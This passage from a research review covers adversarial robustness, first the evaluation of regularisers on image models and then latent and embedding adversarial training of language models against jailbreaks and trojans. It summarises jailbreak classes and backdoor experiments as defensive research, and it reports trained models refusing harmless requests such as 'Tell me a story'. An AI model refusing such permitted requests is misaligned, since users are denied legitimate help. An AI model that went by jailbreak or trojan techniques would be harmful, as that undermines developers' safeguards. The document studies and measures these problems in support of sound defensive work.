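| and APGD-T | 67.39% | 41.67% | 14.73% |
| and FAB-T | 67.38% | 40.74% | 13.43% |
| and Square | 67.38% | 40.74% | 13.43% |

Square broke no further pictures here or on the ℓ∞-trained model with VR. If VR had masked the gradients, Square would probably have broken some pictures that the other attacks missed. This is good evidence that VR's gains on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are real, although these models used a ten-step search for the penalty and the 2025 models used a one-step search.

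In 2025 Dai and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack for their attack sequences. One gain on an unseen attack held up under this test, with ALR raising the ℓ2-trained model's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 5.6 points. When comparing all four penalties, and in their other ablations, they saved time by running only APGD-T and FAB-T, which both use gradients. Judging by the 2022 results, this shortcut probably changed the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures little, but it left out the attack that could most easily reveal gradient masking.

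The tests for StAdv and ReColor are a bigger concern because they used 20 gradient steps with no gradient-free check, and the penalties improved accuracy most on these two attacks. When Dai and colleagues compared the four penalties on ℓ2-trained models, StAdv and ReColor accounted for 61% of ALR's gain in average accuracy over the twelve attacks and 88% of UR's. Over the other ten attacks, ALR's average gain is 2.2 points and UR's is 0.7. If the StAdv and ReColor figures are inflated, little may remain of UR's gain.

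Measured accuracy under ReColor can depend heavily on the number of attack steps. In a separate 2022 experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a model on ten-step ReColor attacks without a penalty. Its accuracy was 86.62% under a ten-step attack and 39.11% under a 100-step attack. With VR at λ = 1, accuracy under the 100-step attack was 72.92%. The longer test showed that the baseline's ten-step result was misleading, and it supported the penalty. The baseline's 48-point drop shows how much a short ReColor test can overstate robustness, although a model trained on ℓ2 attacks can't adapt to a ten-step ReColor search in the same way.

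A stronger attack can also shrink a gain, so testing only with a weaker one can overstate it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's PPGD and LPA attacks limit perturbations by the same estimate of visible difference. In 2022, VR raised the ℓ2-trained model's accuracy by about 21 points under PPGD (from 3.65% to 24.21%), but by only about 4 points under LPA (from 0.49% to 4.12%).

Dai and colleagues repeated their main 2022 experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the training images. For ℓ2-trained models, accuracy under StAdv averaged 1.21% without VR and 33.70% with λ = 1, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 5.27 points. Chance differences between training runs can't explain a gap that large. Repeating the experiment with different seeds can't rule out masking, however, because a weak attack would give misleading results for every seed.

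The 2025 tables for CIFAR-10 list one result per setting, with no measure of spread. No independent group appears to have re-evaluated the ALR or UR models. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a public ranking of defences under many attacks, came before ALR, and its authors include Dai and Mittal.

### Results that need a retest

Some of the 2025 results change with λ in ways that a steady effect of the penalty wouldn't produce. The table shows accuracy under StAdv for CIFAR-10 models trained on other attacks. The penalty strength λ increases from left to right, on a different scale for each penalty.

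| Training attack and penalty | λ | No penalty | Low λ | Middle λ | High λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, ALR | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 7.50% | 51.42% | 17.64% | 40.11% |
| Elastic, VR | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 7.50% | 7.27% | 7.25% | 6.49% |
| ReColor, ALR | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 32.12% |
| ReColor, VR | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 19.46% | 30.85% |
| ReColor, UR | 1, 2, 5 | 0.01% | 5.96% | 17.02% | 44.41% |

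**Elastic.** With ALR, accuracy under StAdv rises by 44 points, falls by 34 and then rises by 22 across the four models. Accuracy under ReColor follows the same pattern (7.92%, 41.84%, 11.84% and 28.38%), as does accuracy under JPEG, so a fault in the StAdv test alone can't be the cause. All four models score below 3% under ℓ2 attacks, which had the stronger test.

VR makes the Elastic result more puzzling. For any one network, VR is at least as large as ALR, so at λ = 0.1 it is at least as strong a penalty. Yet one model scores 7.25% and the other 51.42%. Either the one-step searches behaved very differently or the result depends heavily on the individual training run.

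Variation between seeds or epochs could explain the 34-point drop. Elastic training does not directly train the model to resist ReColor, so its resistance may vary widely from seed to seed. Dai and colleagues also chose the epoch to report by accuracy on the training attack, and accuracy on other attacks may change sharply between neighbouring epochs. But the variation would have to be larger than in 2022. Even with the largest standard deviation measured then, 5.27 points, a 34-point drop would be more than four times the typical difference between two single models.

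The ReColor result looks less suspicious when compared with the other penalties. ALR's accuracy jumps from 0.01% to 32.12% between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, but VR and UR reach similar accuracy more gradually. ALR may have a threshold between those two values, a range that Dai and colleagues didn't sample for it. Training at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4 would show whether its accuracy also rises gradually. Masking is still possible, because all three penalties could weaken the same 20-step attack.

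A third oddity involves models that should be directly comparable. The 2025 paper reports ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models in two places, once in the comparison over twelve attacks and once at the start of an attack sequence. (The second ReColor figure for ALR is the one implied by the published average.)

| Model and source of the figures | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
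| No penalty, twelve attacks | 85.53% | 50.98% | 59.36% | 6.34% | 56.27% |
| No penalty, sequence | 85.93% | 51.44% | 59.48% | 14.87% | 62.48% |
| ALR, twelve attacks | 83.18% | 51.47% | 58.21% | 19.50% | 61.02% |
| ALR, sequence | 83.18% | 51.49% | 58.15% | 34.78% | 68.66% |

The two models without a penalty have different clean accuracies, so they are different networks, and chance could explain some of the gap on StAdv. The two ALR rows have the same clean accuracy to the second decimal and differ by only two test images under ℓ∞, so they probably describe one network. If so, the StAdv tests must have differed, and the weaker one missed adversarial examples for at least 1,528 of the 10,000 test images.

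The ℓ2-trained models without a penalty show the same pattern, with 0.79% and 2.08% under StAdv and 33.69% and 44.94% under ReColor. In all three pairs, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures agree to within a point, while the StAdv and ReColor figures are higher in the sequence results. Different step sizes, or a different treatment of the distortion limit, could produce these differences without masking.

ALR still improves StAdv accuracy for the ℓ∞-trained models within each set of results, by 13 points in the twelve-attack comparison and by 20 in the sequence, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Comparing the baseline from one table with the ALR model from the other would give a gain of 28 points.

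None of these irregularities proves masking, but they make a single StAdv or ReColor result too weak a basis for choosing a penalty or a value of λ.

### A test procedure

Each step below needs a regularised model and a baseline that differs only in having λ = 0. The first four steps need no retraining, and 1,000 test images are enough for them, giving a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points at 20% accuracy.

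1. **Use more steps and restarts.** Run StAdv and ReColor with 20, 100 and 500 steps, then repeat the longest attack from ten random starts. Try several step sizes, and count a picture as correct only if it survives every run. For 1,000 pictures, the ten long runs cost about as much as nine epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The gain is in doubt if the regularised model loses much more accuracy than the baseline. If accuracy is still falling at 500 steps, the test hasn't yet measured it.

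2. **Try attacks that don't use the model's gradients.** Square already does this for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For StAdv, make random changes to a coarse grid of displacements and keep those that raise the loss. Also create adversarial examples on the baseline, and on a regularised model with another seed, and show them to the model under test. These attacks are normally weaker than a gradient attack on the model itself. If they break many pictures that survived step 1, the model is masking its gradients. If they break none, that is only mild reassurance.

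3. **Raise the attack's limit until accuracy reaches zero.** An ℓ2 limit of 27.7 lets an attacker turn any CIFAR-10 picture into the same plain grey square, so no model can score above 10% there on a balanced test set. A competent attack should reach zero long before that. For StAdv, double the limit of 0.05 repeatedly. Accuracy that levels off above zero, or rises as the limit grows, means that the attack is failing.

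4. **Rescale the logits.** Multiply every logit by 10, then by 0.1, and repeat the attacks. The model's true robustness stays the same, but a penalty that shrinks the logits can also weaken some attacks. The original StAdv and ReColor attacks balance a classification term against a distortion term of fixed weight. If the logits are a tenth as large, distortion can count about ten times as much, and the attack makes smaller changes. If rescaling lowers the regularised model's accuracy, keep the lower figure and recalculate the gain.

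5. **Train with several seeds.** Use at least three for each λ, including λ = 0, and report the mean and the spread. Include values of λ on both sides of the chosen one. A gain that is no larger than the usual difference between seeds could be chance. One that vanishes at neighbouring values of λ, as in the Elastic models, isn't dependable enough to use.

6. **Keep some attacks out of tuning.** Once a trainer has used StAdv accuracy to choose λ, StAdv is no longer a fair unseen attack. Choose λ using Snow and Pixel, for instance, and run StAdv and ReColor only on the final models. In the 2025 comparison, the values of λ for ALR, VR and UR are the ones with the highest union accuracy on the same twelve attacks, so the published gains may be slightly optimistic. If the improvement appears only on the attacks used for tuning, the trainer has no evidence of protection against others.

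7. **Report accuracy under each attack.** Give the lowest figure from steps 1 to 4 for every attack, beside clean, average and union accuracy. Then recalculate the average without the two attacks that improved most. If the gain disappears, the penalty helps against those two attacks and the trainer shouldn't claim general robustness to unseen ones.

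## Noise and adversarial perturbations inside language models

An image can be changed by tiny amounts, but a language model's input can't, because the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list) and no token lies a tiny step away from "ship". Gradient steps like those of PGD need a continuous input, so researchers perturb the numbers inside the model instead. The model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights). Each layer then updates these lists, producing hidden activations. Random noise and PGD can be applied to either the embeddings or the hidden activations.

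Trainers can also search for adversarial text directly, but this is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares its embedding method with R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on adversarial text. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial example, while a ten-step embedding search needs 20. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding method.

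Training is faster this way, but the training attack doesn't closely match real ones. It only slightly changes the embeddings of tokens already in the input, whereas a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) often adds or replaces many tokens. Nearly every text attack is therefore an unseen attack for these models.

Early work on perturbing embeddings mostly aimed to improve ordinary accuracy. *FreeLB* (2019) added adversarial perturbations to the embeddings during fine-tuning so that models would generalise better. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that embedding perturbations improved generalisation, but that perturbing the text itself gave better robustness.

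### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations. Split the model into *f*, the layers up to a chosen point, and *g*, the layers after it. LAT then minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where θ stands for all the weights, *x*ᵢ is a training input, *y*ᵢ is the desired output and ε limits the perturbation δᵢ. This is adversarial training at a different point in the network, with PGD searching over the activations instead of the input. Unlike ALR, it adds no separate penalty.

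If ε is fixed, a network can weaken the perturbation by enlarging its activations, without becoming any more robust. Llama models rescale the activations before each layer uses them, so doubling the activations would roughly halve the perturbation's effect. Setting ε as a fraction of the activations' size prevents this.

### What the first experiments found

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with adding random noise to the activations. They first implanted eight trojans (hidden faults triggered by particular inputs) in each model. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with each method and tested them on the trojans and on attacks absent from training.

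Casper and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise text that describes injuries, and tested it on unseen attacks consisting of misleading passages written by people. They also trained Llama-2-7B-chat on undesirable text, then used one of two datasets to try to make it forget that text. In both text tasks, the ordinary adversarial training perturbed embeddings.

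For each method, they saved many versions of the model and drew a frontier through those with the best combinations of clean and robust performance. The percentages below show how much each method enlarged the area under this frontier.

| Task | Unseen attacks or undesirable text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Images | LAT's gain 68% larger | LAT's gain 68% larger for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
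| Injury classification | LAT's gain 1.1% larger | LAT's gain 1.0% larger |
| Generation, Anthropic-HH data | No clear difference | LAT better |
| Generation, BeaverTails data | LAT better | Adversarial training better |

In the large image result, LAT was compared with a weak baseline, because ordinary adversarial training made most of the saved models less robust to the 18 unseen attacks than they were before. LAT also acted after the last convolutional block, where only averaging and a linear layer remain. There it mostly enlarges the margins between classes in the final features, and it never searches for a damaging picture. Its improvement against the 18 attacks provides little evidence about perturbing the middle of a language model.

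On text the gains were about 1%, and the choice of layer may explain part of them. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose those with high clean and robust performance. For injury classification, their published comparison of layers uses the same human-written attacks as the main test, so those attacks were used in tuning, though not in training.

Under some settings and stopping times, each of the three methods entrenched a trojan in Llama-2 when used to fine-tune it on clean data. Fine-tuning can therefore worsen a fault that appears in neither the training data nor the perturbations.

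### Random noise had little chance

On images, latent adversarial training (LAT) produced every point on the frontier between clean and robust performance, beating both random noise and adversarial training. In the injury task, it did better only where clean and robust performance were about equally good. Casper and colleagues plot the noise results but don't give numbers for the gap between noise and LAT.

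The noise had the same length as the LAT perturbations, which puts noise at a large disadvantage, as the linear image classifier showed. In DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 1,024 activations per token, noise would move a linear output only about a fortieth as far as the worst perturbation of the same length. In Llama-2-7B, it would move the output about an eightieth as far. GR's noise on images, by contrast, was about 22 times as long as the ℓ2 attack.

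The result shows that adversarial perturbations beat random ones of equal length, but not that they would beat noise large enough to change the outputs as much. Neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor the later study of targeted LAT included random noise.

Random changes during training can improve robustness when they resemble the attack. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tested models on adversarial tokenisation, which splits the same text into unusual tokens. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen splits improved robustness to this attack. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it also brought the hidden activations for different splits of the same word closer together, especially in the deeper layers. Because the noise and the attack both change how text is split, we can't infer from this result whether noise protects against other kinds of attack.

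*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text when the model answers. This defence needs no change to training, so its results can't be used to compare training methods.

### Targeted perturbations and a term for ordinary inputs

Casper and colleagues' perturbations push the model away from the right output in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, push it towards a particular bad one. Each harmful request *x* comes with a refusal *c* and a harmful answer *r*. The search looks for the perturbation that minimises

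$$-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The weight update uses the same expression with *r* and *c* exchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, at four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit.

A model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything. For Llama-3-8B, they therefore add a term on ordinary conversations:

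$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}+\sum_{(x,y)}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the new model gives the same probabilities as the original. Unlike ALR, this term compares two networks on the same unperturbed input. It preserves ordinary behaviour but does not directly improve robustness. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the KL term with ordinary training on helpful conversations. They say the KL version generally worked better, but their main results use each version on a different model.

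The table gives their Llama-3 results. None of the jailbreak classes appeared in training. Refusal training uses the same requests and answers without perturbations, and the last column shows results for training with perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden activations.

| | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
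| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| *Success of attacks:* | | | |
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Model-written prompts | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text, two attacks | 15.1%, 19.7% | 1.0%, 3.9% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompts with optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Perturbations helped against every class of attack that refusal training had not already stopped, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The effects of the hidden and embedding perturbations can't be separated using the table. On Llama-2, embedding perturbations alone had already brought all six attack success rates to 4.3% or below, so LAT had little room to improve them, though adding it gave the best average robustness. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.622 to 0.586. The share of harmless requests answered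 rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, but this increase was within the uncertainty.

On Llama-3, untargeted LAT was much less robust than targeted LAT to prefilled answers and to one of the optimised-text attacks, and comparable or slightly worse on most others, but it did less damage to general performance.

Targeted LAT also helped against trojans whose trigger the trainer didn't know. Sheshadri and colleagues rated answers with a model that scores safer answers higher. For one of five trojaned models, the score with the trigger present was −6.95 initially, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the same training with LAT. Without the trigger, LAT lowered the score slightly, from 4.13 to 3.92. LAT also lowered MMLU scores by about one point for most of the models, though one version lost 2.3.

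They also attacked the weights. After training models to forget hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, they retrained each one repeatedly on two examples. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so LAT helped but was still a poor defence.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether embedding perturbations alone protect against text-based attacks. Their first method, CAT, trains the model to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely under the perturbation, and also trains it on ordinary conversations. Their second method, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations because its loss measures how much the answers' probabilities change relative to the original model.

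| Model and training | MMLU | Harmless commands answered | Optimised suffixes | Evolved prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 38.9% | 100% | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 38.3% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
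| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 37.5% | 100% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

The last three columns show how often attacks succeeded. Each figure is based on 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Protection carried over from embedding attacks to text attacks, but unevenly. CAT reduced the success of optimised suffixes on every model, but did nothing against model-written prompts on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. Conversational ability declined more than the MMLU scores suggest, with Mistral's MT-Bench score falling from 6.74 to 5.81 out of 10.

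The perturbation was essential to CAPO's robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbation, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points with ten search steps and 62.5 with one. Training with one step reduced general accuracy slightly more than training with ten, and they tested the one-step model only on optimised suffixes. One-step training therefore seems worth trying, but these results don't rule out the sudden collapses seen when training on images.

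### Refusals of harmless requests

A low attack success rate is worth little if the model also refuses harmless requests. Phi-3-mini with CAT answered only 65% of harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", and R2D2 answered 42.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused to tell a story when commanded to, but complied when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful training requests were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

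General benchmarks can miss refusals of harmless commands. R2D2 refused 5.4% of MMLU questions in chat format (308 of 5,700), but more than half of the harmless commands. Conversely, Zephyr-7B trained on embedding perturbations answered almost every harmless command but refused 217 MMLU questions. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which perturbs a model by removing an internal signal linked to refusal, reports a refusal rate on MMLU of at most 0.1%. This is reassuring about exam questions, but harmless commands worded like the harmful ones would be a more demanding test.

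### Layer and size

The best layer to perturb varied with the model and the task. Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2, but for images they perturbed the end of the network. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. Both groups describe LAT as sensitive to its settings, so anyone training a new model will probably have to search for the best layer again.

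The size of the perturbation, ε, also matters, but the evidence on embeddings is contradictory. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that a larger ε gives more robustness and less general ability, as one would expect. Their appendix describes the opposite, with MMLU accuracy rising from 0 to about 0.39 and the optimised-suffix attack becoming easier as ε grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. Neither trend is reliable enough to guide training. For the much smaller BERT-base, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found the best trade-off at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.0001 on the embeddings. Embeddings differ in scale between models, so these values of ε are not comparable.

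*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why training with embedding perturbations protects against text attacks. It analyses a simplified model with linear attention that learns from examples in its prompt, and an attacker who alters the last few examples. Real language models are far from linear, so the analysis makes it plausible that robustness to embedding perturbations transfers to text attacks in those models, but it doesn't predict how much.

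### Later results are mixed

Dékány and colleagues' *MixAT* (2025) trains on both embedding perturbations and adversarial text. They found that this protected against a wider range of attacks than earlier methods that used only one of the two. The result is consistent with the gaps in CAT's protection against model-written prompts, since embedding perturbations cover only small changes around the existing text.

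*SecPO* (2026) found that training with embedding perturbations protected against prompt injection no better than training on a fixed set of adversarial texts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was between 2.2% and 7.0% across six embedding-perturbation configurations, compared with 1.8% for the fixed texts. The best configuration may be no different from this baseline. *SecPO* uses text attacks in its remaining experiments.

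*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that LAT needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce usefulness. LAT doesn't always need that many, because Casper and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-2 on 10,000. The paper proposes applying LAT to statements about personality traits, which reportedly matches the robustness of standard LAT with a thousandth of the data. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement while training teaches it to hold its position.

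### Do the gains survive stronger tests?

The measured success of an attack depends heavily on which grader is used. Sheshadri and colleagues used two automatic graders. For Llama-2 with embedding perturbations, the success rate of model-written prompts was 3.0% under one and 17.7% under the other. The defences ranked similarly under both, so their gains look real, but the remaining risk could be several times the lower figure. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that the grader with the higher figure sometimes counts failed attacks as successes.

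They found by hand some prompts that still worked on their Llama-3 model. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the embedding attack, which then broke every model. This suggests that the embedding search was working properly, but it can't show that searches over text were equally effective.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to optimised suffixes, and propose using the first, which takes less compute to measure, as a proxy for the second. The published p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation used only four models. All four were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, so the correlation may not hold for other models or other classes of attack.

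Circuit breakers, a related defence, train a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. Their developers reported that unseen single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, but in independent tests reported in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), attacks spread over several turns succeeded 54.2% of the time. The main LAT and CAT experiments include no multi-turn attacks, so it is unknown whether either method would resist them any better.

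Even a thorough test would leave some doubt about a language model's robustness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats Nicholas Carlini's observation that nobody knows how to check whether a model resists all adversarial text, because searching for such text is so hard. With images, a tester can at least run a strong gradient attack within a known limit on the size of the perturbation.

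None of these experiments compares ALR, VR, UR and GR on a language model. A fair comparison would start every method from the same model and dataset, and scale the noise until it changed the outputs about as much as the adversarial perturbation does. It would keep at least one class of jailbreak out of both training and tuning, use more than one grader, and count refusals of harmless commands written in the same style as the harmful ones.
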